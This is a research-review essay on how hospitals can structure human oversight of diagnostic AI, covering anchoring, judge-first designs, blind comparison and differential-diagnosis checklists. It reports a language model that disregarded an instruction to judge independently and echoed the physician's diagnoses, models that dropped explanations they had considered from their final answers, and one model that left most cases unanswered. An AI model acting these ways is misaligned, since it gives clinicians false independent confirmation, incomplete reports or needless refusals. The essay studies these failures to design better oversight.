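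A hospital should expect a smaller opportunity than this. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and they rejected several where AI was already close to perfect. The opportunity cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so if an AI is right 97% of the time, people can correct it in at most three cases in a hundred. The human score also came from three people voting, and a single overseer would probably do worse.

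The study also compared two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, in random order and with no preference indicated. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided tasks.

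Although those changes were small, people became much less useful as a check. On items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided tasks. On items that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the divided tasks. By the formula, the candidate answers reduced the opportunity from 12.7% of all items to about 7%, and the ceiling from 78% to about 72%.

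On some tasks, people who had help missed more of the errors that matter most. In one dataset, people working without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided tasks. Accuracy on safe plans went up with both kinds of help, so an organisation that looked only at average accuracy could miss the decline on unsafe plans.

Showing people alternatives may not stop them from fixing on the AI's top answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying and 16% in one about responses to emotional conversations. Choosing at random from three would have given 33%. People could not see the ranking, so they were not deferring to it. Perhaps the wrong answer came with the most persuasive rationale, or perhaps it appealed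 to people for the same reasons that the AI ranked it first.

The divided tasks rarely worked as intended either. In the cultural-knowledge dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People were supposed to contribute where the AI's confidence was low, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons between kinds of help are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the falls in accuracy. The models in the comparison also answered separately, and their answers were not always the advice that people saw. The estimate of opportunity without help is more reliable because it does not depend on comparing conditions.

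They also tried to use this opportunity with software that chose between the person's answer and the AI's on each item, mostly with rules that compared how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Confidence was a weak guide to who was right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68 and agreement among the human raters 0.64.

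Shi and colleagues caught and corrected two mistakes in their own data before publishing, and both are useful warnings to anyone measuring oversight. In one dataset, the condition without help at first had about seven answers per question, while the others had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the imbalance alone made help look harmful. In another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the answers that people without help had given, because those answers were typed in an unexpected format. This made the divided tasks look better than they were.

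### What the wider evidence shows

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They measured differences in standard deviations because the tasks were scored differently. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this shortfall disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

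The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. There may also be a simpler reason, illustrated by the 1,000-case example. The further ahead the AI is, the more correct answers people can spoil and the fewer errors they can fix.

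*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, describes a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read papers. It reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. Newer AI has therefore not closed the gap. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of them whether the person added anything.

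Pairs did better by both standards in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is promising for designers, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Results also varied enormously, and an average across essays, software and diagnoses predicts little about a particular emergency department.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyse the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and argue that the poor average partly reflects how researchers run these experiments. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case, so most participants could not learn when the AI was reliable. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, human–AI pairs tended to outperform the better of the person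 or the AI working alone (by 0.30, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. No experiment in the set directly compared people with and without feedback, so the idea still needs that test. Feedback would also be harder to provide on a hospital ward, where the correct diagnosis may take days to emerge.

The clinical evidence follows the same pattern but is thinner. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* includes a summary of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Just two provided comparable figures on diagnostic accuracy, and the combined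 estimate was too imprecise to show whether the models helped or harmed. In two studies, scores that combined diagnosis and management improved by about five percentage points. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI.

### When a reviewer adds nothing to accuracy

A reviewer doesn't change the AI's accuracy if she accepts every answer or if her good and bad overrides cancel out. If she is right only when the AI is also right, the opportunity to improve on it is zero, however hard she tries. This opportunity shrinks for every reviewer as the AI improves. If the AI in the 1,000-case example improved from 900 right to 970 and the person stayed at 800, she could correct at most 30 errors and would be wrong on at least 170 cases that the AI got right.

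A reviewer who has information the AI lacks can catch errors that a more careful reading of the same record would miss. An emergency physician can ask the patient whether her calf hurts, or notice a surgical scar, while the AI has only the record. The hospital loses much of that advantage if it has someone review the same record on a screen in another building.

A reviewer may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that tests of whether clinicians follow AI at the right times overlook other benefits. These systems also aim to save clinicians time and effort. A hospital should also measure those savings rather than assume them, since Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving when they combined three studies.

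Accountability means that a particular person must answer for a decision and explain what went wrong. Contestability means that the people affected can challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it. A suspect whom a risk tool rates as dangerous needs to be able to challenge that rating even if the tool is right about most people, because his own file may contain a false record. Accuracy figures do not show whether he can, so an organisation would have to check whether people know they can object, how long an answer takes and how often an objection changes the outcome. Researchers rarely check these things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but seldom tested either.

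These reasons can justify keeping a person involved, but they do not require letting her overrule the AI whenever she chooses. With the reviewer in the example, 15 fewer decisions per thousand are correct, and the affected patients get nothing in return if she is there only to be answerable. The hospital could keep her responsible for the decision and available to hear objections, but ask her to state a reason or get a second opinion before she overrules the AI on the kinds of case where her overrides have usually been wrong.

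## Deciding whether the person or the AI judges first

A hospital can measure how well a physician uses the AI's advice only if it has her answer from before she saw it, which is one reason to have her judge first. The order also affects her decision and can make it better or worse.

In an AI-first arrangement, the physician with the chest-pain patient reads the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia before forming her own. In an AI-second arrangement, she commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The two can also work blind, each without access to the other's answer until someone compares the answers. Or the AI can make suggestions while she is still questioning and examining the patient.

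Much of the argument about order concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Showing the AI's answer first is quick, but it anchors people on that answer whether it is right or wrong. Having the physician judge first protects her own view and keeps her in practice at diagnosing, which may slow the loss of skill, but it takes longer and she may anchor on her own mistake. If neither sees the other's answer, the two judgments stay independent, but another person is needed when they conflict. Only live suggestions, made during the consultation, can change which facts she collects. A prompt to ask about recent surgery is most useful while the patient is still in front of her, but a wrong suggestion at that point can misdirect the whole consultation.

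### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements that doctors explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead judge whether the AI is good overall.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or giving their own answer, which they could then update.

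When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time. The figure was 27% with the three forcing designs and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% with it and 56% without), which suggests that people also did not follow some good advice.

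The three designs did about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second delay. People who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so asking people which design they prefer can be misleading.

Professionals who judge first may hardly use the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing them. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the ones where they and the AI had disagreed. The AI was more accurate than either group, so the eight probably should have changed more.

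On findings that experts usually agree on, the AI-first radiologists did slightly better when the AI was right (96% vs. 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% vs. 66%). The order mattered least for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group reported it 67% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully when more was at stake.

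### Seventy clinicians and two orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two orders in medical diagnosis. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI-first group gave the AI each case and read its analysis before answering. The AI-second group answered using their normal reference sources, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. In both groups, the AI could then compare the two sets of answers, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

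| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders led to higher scores than conventional resources, so the pair passed the previous section's person-alone test. Neither order differed significantly from the AI alone, so the pair showed no complementarity. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval from 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient.

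The 75% figure comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Seeing the analysis also made some answers worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of AI-second cases, though they rose in 36%.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used the same six cases and scoring scheme, but ordinary access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. The AI working alone did about equally well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the structured comparison.

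That explanation is plausible, but the trials had different physicians and graders, and the later group had more experience with AI. The results are also closer than they look. As Sánchez points out, the earlier trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Its confidence interval runs from −4 to 8 points, which includes the 6.8-point gain in the AI-second group.

### The AI can anchor on the physician

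Everett and colleagues also reported a problem that has received much less attention than the scores. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but when they read the transcripts, it seemed not to be doing so.

To check, they took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's list of five possible diagnoses with the three that a physician in the AI-second group had given. All three appeared in the AI's list in 14 of the 29 cases (48%) where the AI had received the physician's answers, and in one of the 29 (3%) where it had not. For recommended next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the AI-first cases.

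The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and it covered only two of the six written cases. Still, the gap is very large, even though an explicit instruction was supposed to prevent it. A language model still processes text it is told to disregard, so the instruction is not equivalent to withholding the text.

A second opinion that repeats the overseer's own is worse than none. Suppose the physician in the chest-pain case enters pneumonia, bronchitis and a strained muscle. If the AI returns a list that includes all three, she may take this as independent confirmation, even though the AI has partly copied her. Each copied diagnosis also takes a place on the list that might have gone to a clot.

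This problem also complicates the comparison between the two orders, because the AI-second physicians may have received a less independent opinion. That could account for some of the AI-first group's advantage on final diagnosis and next steps. A fair test would withhold the physician's answers from the AI in both groups, but no one has yet run one.

### When the AI starts to fail

The AI in that trial was usually right, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI gets worse. After being told that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.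 The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Average scores fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not prevent the fall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% in the AI-first group. The groups' scores diverged across the four blocks by more than chance would readily explain. However, with 24 people in each group and scores that varied this much, a last-block gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The experiment provides no evidence that judging first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

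The participants who judged first gave good answers before seeing the AI's, and their accuracy stayed steady throughout. But their confidence in those answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that when participants disagreed with the AI, they doubted themselves rather than the system. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

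The participants were fairly inexperienced (37.5% were final-year medical students), but experience made no difference to the results. The AI also failed more abruptly than most real systems would, going from 90% right to completely wrong within 40 cases. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. This may have confused people, though it did not lower their accuracy before they saw the AI's answer.

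### Why both trials can be right

People in both trials moved partway towards the AI's answer, whether they or the AI judged first. This helped when the AI was mostly right and hurt when it was failing. How much it matters depends on how people respond when they and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

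Suppose a physician behaves like this on yes-or-no questions, and that she alone is right 75% of the time. Let *h* be her accuracy, *a* the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of right answers she keeps when the AI is wrong, and *s* the share of wrong answers she gives up when the AI is right. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, her final accuracy is:

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*k* + (1 − *h*)*as*

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.675 + 0.060 + 0.077, or about 81%. With an AI that is always wrong, only the middle term remains, and her accuracy is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. The physician's habits are the same in both cases, but the first AI raises her accuracy by six points and the second lowers it by 15. To do well with both, she would have to notice that the AI had changed, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice such a change.

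Judging first can protect people from wrong AI advice in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. Two of the groups received AI advice, half of it deliberately misleading, as they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 written classroom scenarios. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own plan and reason beforehand got both right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the wrong advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the advice-first group. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well.

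Trainee teachers answering multiple-choice questions face very different conditions from emergency department staff, and Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance. But the experiment differed from the heart-sound one in ways that could matter. The trainees had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, and they could reread the evidence in the scenario. The heart-sound participants had only a brief recording and were told that the AI was 96% accurate. No experiment has tested whether these differences explain the results.

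### Keeping both judgments blind

Berger and colleagues used their datasets mainly to test an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. By recombining judgments that people had already made, the researchers estimated that in all ten datasets this arrangement would do better than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

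Blind comparison has an advantage over advice because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received advice changed their minds about half as often. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, and when the AI was wrong, blind comparison was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so it suits a reliable AI but is a poor safeguard if the AI is often wrong.

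Blind comparison also needs more staff. The second person had to decide 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of the gain comes from adding another judge. With a strong performer as the second person, blind comparison beat AI advice by 17 points for weak performers and 5.6 points for strong ones, but with a weak performer as the second person, it did slightly worse than AI advice.

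This analysis did not test the arrangement on live cases, where the second person would know that a case was disputed and might behave differently. The datasets also involved choices between two options, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. When a physician suspects pneumonia and the AI suspects a clot, a second physician could easily suggest a third diagnosis. Blind comparison is therefore easier to apply to screening images than to open-ended diagnosis.

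### Suggestions during the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI that listens to a consultation and continuously suggests diagnoses, questions and examinations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with the AI and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

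When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same first diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, because some cases mislead both people and AI. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of how often seeing the suggestion caused the mistake, but its interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very serious.

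The AI seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases and to do slight harm in the easiest, but this pattern is probably exaggerated. The researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without the AI often got wrong, so a case where those doctors were unlucky would count as hard and make the AI look better. Those doctors also had no reference sources, which they would have in practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

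Live suggestions make it difficult to separate the two judgments. The AI's only information is the doctor's questions and the patient's answers, so if the doctor never asks about surgery, the AI may not have that information. The doctor's questions also depend partly on what the AI has suggested. Nobody can then tell what the doctor would have concluded alone, so a hospital cannot count how often doctors switched rightly or wrongly. A possible compromise is to let the AI suggest questions during the consultation but hold back its diagnoses until the doctor has recorded hers. The trial tested suggested questions and diagnoses together, so we don't know from it whether the questions alone would help.

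### A sealed first judgment

There is a reasonable argument for having the physician judge first in a case like the chest-pain patient's, provided that the hospital hides her judgment from the AI. Each then forms an initial opinion without being influenced by the other. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in a written scenario made her own assessment before looking at the AI's. But the evidence that judging first improves decisions is mixed, so a hospital should introduce the procedure as a trial and measure the results.

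The physician first records her leading diagnosis, the alternatives she is considering, her confidence and the finding that most supports her answer. The software shows the AI's answer only when she has finished. The form should require a diagnosis, because a busy physician will type "chest pain" to get past a screen that accepts any text.

The software then has to keep that entry from the AI. Telling the AI to ignore it is not enough, as the overlap in diagnoses showed. The AI should work in a separate session, from a copy of the record made before the physician entered her judgment. That copy will still reveal her thinking if she had already written "likely pneumonia" in her notes or ordered antibiotics, so the AI should run before she does either, or the copy should leave out her impressions and orders.

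At the reveal, she sees both lists side by side, with the diagnoses that appear in only one of them marked. Ordinary software should produce this comparison, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the language model failed to display it in 10% of AI-second cases.

If she changes her answer, she gives a reason based on the patient. She can cite a knee operation three weeks ago as a reason to suspect a clot, but not the AI's conclusion that a clot was likely. This rule could discourage changes by making them more work than keeping the original answer, and people who judge first already change their answers too rarely. The hospital could also ask for an equally short reason when she keeps an answer that differs from the AI's.

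Finally, the software logs her first answer, the AI's answer and her final decision. The log could reveal a failing AI even if no physician notices. On yes-or-no questions, a physician who is right 75% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in about 30% of cases. If the AI started getting every answer wrong, they would disagree in 75% of cases. The hospital could see that rise before learning any of the correct diagnoses.

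| Step | Time for the physician | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a first judgment | No clear increase among the veterinary radiologists; about a minute more per case than AI-first among the 70 clinicians | Experiments disagree about the benefit |
| Keep it from the AI | None, if the software does it | No trial of whether it improves decisions |
| Reveal both answers | Reading time, which no trial measured separately | Worked as part of a larger design; no separate test |
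| Give a reason for any change | Unknown, and only in cases where she changes her answer | Untested |
| Log all the answers | None, but someone has to analyse the log | Untested as a safeguard |

The AI-second clinicians averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference of about a minute that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra minute per case would add half an hour to the shift of a physician who sees 30 patients. Most departments could spare the time only for selected patients, such as those who could die if a diagnosis were missed.

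The seal should also have an exception for emergencies. If the AI detects something that needs treatment within minutes, the software should show the warning immediately and record that the physician saw it before she made her own judgment.

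## Listing the possible explanations

When the physician seals her first judgment, she records her leading diagnosis and the alternatives to it. Every later check depends on those alternatives, because she cannot look for evidence of a clot, ask how common clots are after knee surgery or order the scan that would show one unless someone has thought of a clot. The possible explanations should therefore be written down before anyone argues for one of them.

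A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which missed diagnoses often come from never considering the right condition or from premature closure, which means settling on one condition before the evidence supports it. The conditions a doctor has in mind also influence which questions she asks and how she interprets the answers, so she can miss a condition she never considered even as evidence for it arrives.

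### Five steps and a worked case

1. The physician and the AI each list the conditions that could explain the findings, without access to the other's list.
2. Ordinary software merges the lists, removes duplicates and puts the entries in alphabetical order.
3. The software adds the dangerous conditions that the hospital has decided must appear for this symptom, even if they are unlikely.
4. The software adds "none of these", which nobody can delete.
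5. The physician writes beside each entry the finding that would best separate it from the others.

Suppose the physician with the chest-pain patient lists pneumonia and a strained chest muscle, and the AI lists pneumonia and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). Neither lists a clot, but the hospital's rule for chest pain adds it, along with three other conditions that can kill quickly.

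| Explanation | Source | Finding that would help separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung | Rule | A blocked artery on a CT scan with contrast dye |
| Collapsed lung | Rule | Air around the lung on the chest X-ray |
| Heart attack | Rule | Typical changes on a heart tracing, or rising troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) |
| Pericarditis | AI | Widespread changes on the heart tracing, and pain that eases when she leans forward |
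| Pneumonia | Both | Infected-looking lung on the CT scan, with clear arteries |
| Strained chest muscle | Physician | The same pain when someone presses the muscle, and clear scans |
| Torn aorta | Rule | A tear in the artery wall on a CT scan |
| None of these | Always present | An important finding that no other entry explains |

The right-hand column omits the findings the AI cited for pneumonia because a clot could also cause them. The X-ray she already has makes a collapsed lung unlikely, and the CT scan would best distinguish pneumonia from a clot. A patient can have both, so confirming pneumonia does not rule out a clot.

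Listing an explanation does not oblige the physician to test for it. A heart tracing takes minutes and does no harm, but a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, so the physician still has to judge whether a clot is likely enough to justify one.

No trial has tested these five steps together. The evidence concerns the separate parts, and it is stronger for some than for others.

### Naming conditions and asking for alternatives

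Kämmer and colleagues gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students could choose from 30 tests before giving a diagnosis. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another also had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with a checklist of 17 conditions, which contained the right diagnosis for only half of their patients. The researchers had told them that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

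| | Right final diagnosis | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 49% | No list | 59 |
| Asked to write a list | 53% | 69% | 65 |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 |
| Checklist without it | 43% | 66% | 68 |

The checklist helped a great deal when it contained the right diagnosis. Asking students to write a list made little difference. The four-point gain could easily be chance, as could the six-point loss with an incomplete checklist. Other experiments that Kämmer and colleagues review also found little benefit from general advice to consider alternatives. A hospital's rule should therefore name the conditions to add, because an instruction to "consider other causes" is unlikely to achieve much.

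People can list the right explanation and still not choose it. Students who wrote a list without a checklist included the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, so they listed it and passed over it in about one case in six. This is a reason to pair each entry with a finding that would distinguish it from the others, though the experiment did not test that step.

The confidence figures support keeping "none of these" on the list. After adjustment for case difficulty, both kinds of checklist raised physicians' confidence by about ten points, whether or not the checklist included the right diagnosis. A physician who sees seven plausible conditions may feel she has considered every possibility.

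Checklists added roughly 50 to 80 seconds per case. They did not lead students to order more tests, but this is weak evidence about overtesting in a hospital, because tests in the simulation cost nothing and students without a checklist already ordered 24 of the 30. Experienced physicians may also need fewer reminders than students. Kämmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which considering alternatives improved accuracy only if doctors did so early. The physician should therefore write her list in the first few minutes, so that the merged list appears while she can still question and examine the patient.

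### AI systems also settle too early

An AI may not reliably supply the missing alternatives, even though it has read about far more diseases than any physician. Language models are better at naming a diagnosis than at listing the possibilities. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 of them on 29 written cases. According to Mass General Brigham, the American hospital group behind the study, all of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But every model failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, according to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine.

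That 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is because an answer with one omission counted as a failure. With partial credit, accuracy was around 75%, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. Partial credit is the fairer measure for a merged list, since the physician and the hospital's rule can add what the AI omits.

Models can also add useful possibilities to a clinician's assessment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of nearly 1,500 AI responses to cases from African primary care. Reviewers judged that the AI considered the alternatives well, or rightly endorsed the clinician's own list, in 83% of responses, and did so only partly in 15%. In one partial answer, about a five-year-old who had been snoring for a month, the AI focused on sinusitis and did not consider enlarged adenoids.

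When evidence arrives gradually, models often answer too early, and letting them reason for longer does not fix this. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built 1,050 cases from published medical reports and revealed the findings one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point at which the findings left only one possible diagnosis. Seven of the tested models also ran in a "thinking" mode, which lets a model reason at length before answering. These seven answered too early in 25% to 99% of cases without thinking and in 94% to 99.7% with it, and thinking mode sharply lowered accuracy for most of them.

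When Feng and colleagues blocked every answer until the marked point, accuracy on the cases that the models had rushed rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. A hospital cannot copy this directly, because nobody on a ward knows in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. The team also built a more practical system. Before the model's proposed diagnosis can be submitted, a second call to the same model, in a fresh context, must identify and quote the findings that favour it over rival diagnoses. Software then checks that the quotations match the record. The system also draws on a library of findings that distinguish diseases doctors easily confuse.

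Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points in the five models that used this system. The largest gain was in a model that had left 60% of cases unanswered, so much of that gain came from reducing its excessive caution. In a smaller test, removing the second call lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, while removing the library lowered it by 9 to 14.5. Knowing which findings separate the candidates therefore seems to have mattered more than a second look, which is encouraging for the fifth step of the procedure. But Feng and colleagues gave the models the ten candidates, so the results don't measure how well a model would have listed them itself.

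Models also often fail to reject every option when all of them are wrong. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right answer from 250 medical exam questions and told five models that they could decline to choose. The models still picked one of the remaining wrong answers 55% to 81% of the time. An instruction to be cautious reduced the average from about 70% to 48%, though it also made one model noticeably less accurate on ordinary questions. Software should always add "None of these" to the list, because an AI will often fail to suggest it.

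In the same team's tests on health conversations, models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases that lacked important information but showed no sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% of obviously urgent cases. A model could miss the urgency of the chest-pain patient's case and answer too soon, because her symptoms look like an ordinary chest infection.

Early mistakes can also persist. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models request information over three rounds in 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right at the end. Stricter marking explains some of this, because the last round required the exact subtype of the disease. About half of the diagnoses that were right at first also lost marks by then.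 Models differed greatly, with one correcting all six of its early mistakes and another only one of 14.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes between an AI that is too confident in a diagnosis, one that answers when it should ask for more information, and one that favours common diseases over other plausible ones. These failures have different remedies, and listing more possible diagnoses directly addresses only the bias towards common diseases.

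### Structured methods do not always improve the AI's list

A hospital could tell the AI to follow a formal method for generating explanations. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with HypoArena, a set of 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigation, computer failures and biomedical research. They took finished reports, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose explanations or predictions worth investigating. An AI judge compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings.

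Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 analytic techniques, such as structured brainstorming and a method for scoring competing explanations against the evidence. The techniques raised the average rating of nine models and lowered that of six. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of 58. Without help, the strongest and weakest models were more than 300 points apart. Stronger models did not benefit consistently more or less than weaker ones.

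The effect of the techniques also varied by field. They improved 12 of the 15 models in accident investigation but made 13 of the 15 worse in biomedicine. The task may explain part of this difference, because the accident cases allowed any number of explanations while the biomedical cases asked for a single hypothesis. Diagnosis also allows any number of explanations, but HypoArena contains no diagnostic cases, so a hospital would have to test its own model on its own cases.

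Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' intermediate work. In several cases, a model had identified a number of plausible explanations but submitted only a few of them. The researchers call this "candidate compression". An easy precaution would be to have the software save the AI's full list before asking it for a conclusion. Otherwise the AI could consider a clot in its working but leave it out of the answer that the physician reads.

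A high rating in HypoArena means that the AI judge found a set of explanations well grounded, varied and useful, not that the set contained the true cause. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judge overall, but agreed with it much less in biomedicine.

### Reading a ranked list is a different intervention

The students in Berlin wrote their own lists, whereas many AI products show the physician a finished list with the AI's top-ranked explanation first. The two practices look similar, so people can easily take an argument for the first as evidence for the second.

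In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how a finished list of possible diagnoses affects radiologists' accuracy. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, giving 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

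| Format | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Followed the AI's top answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

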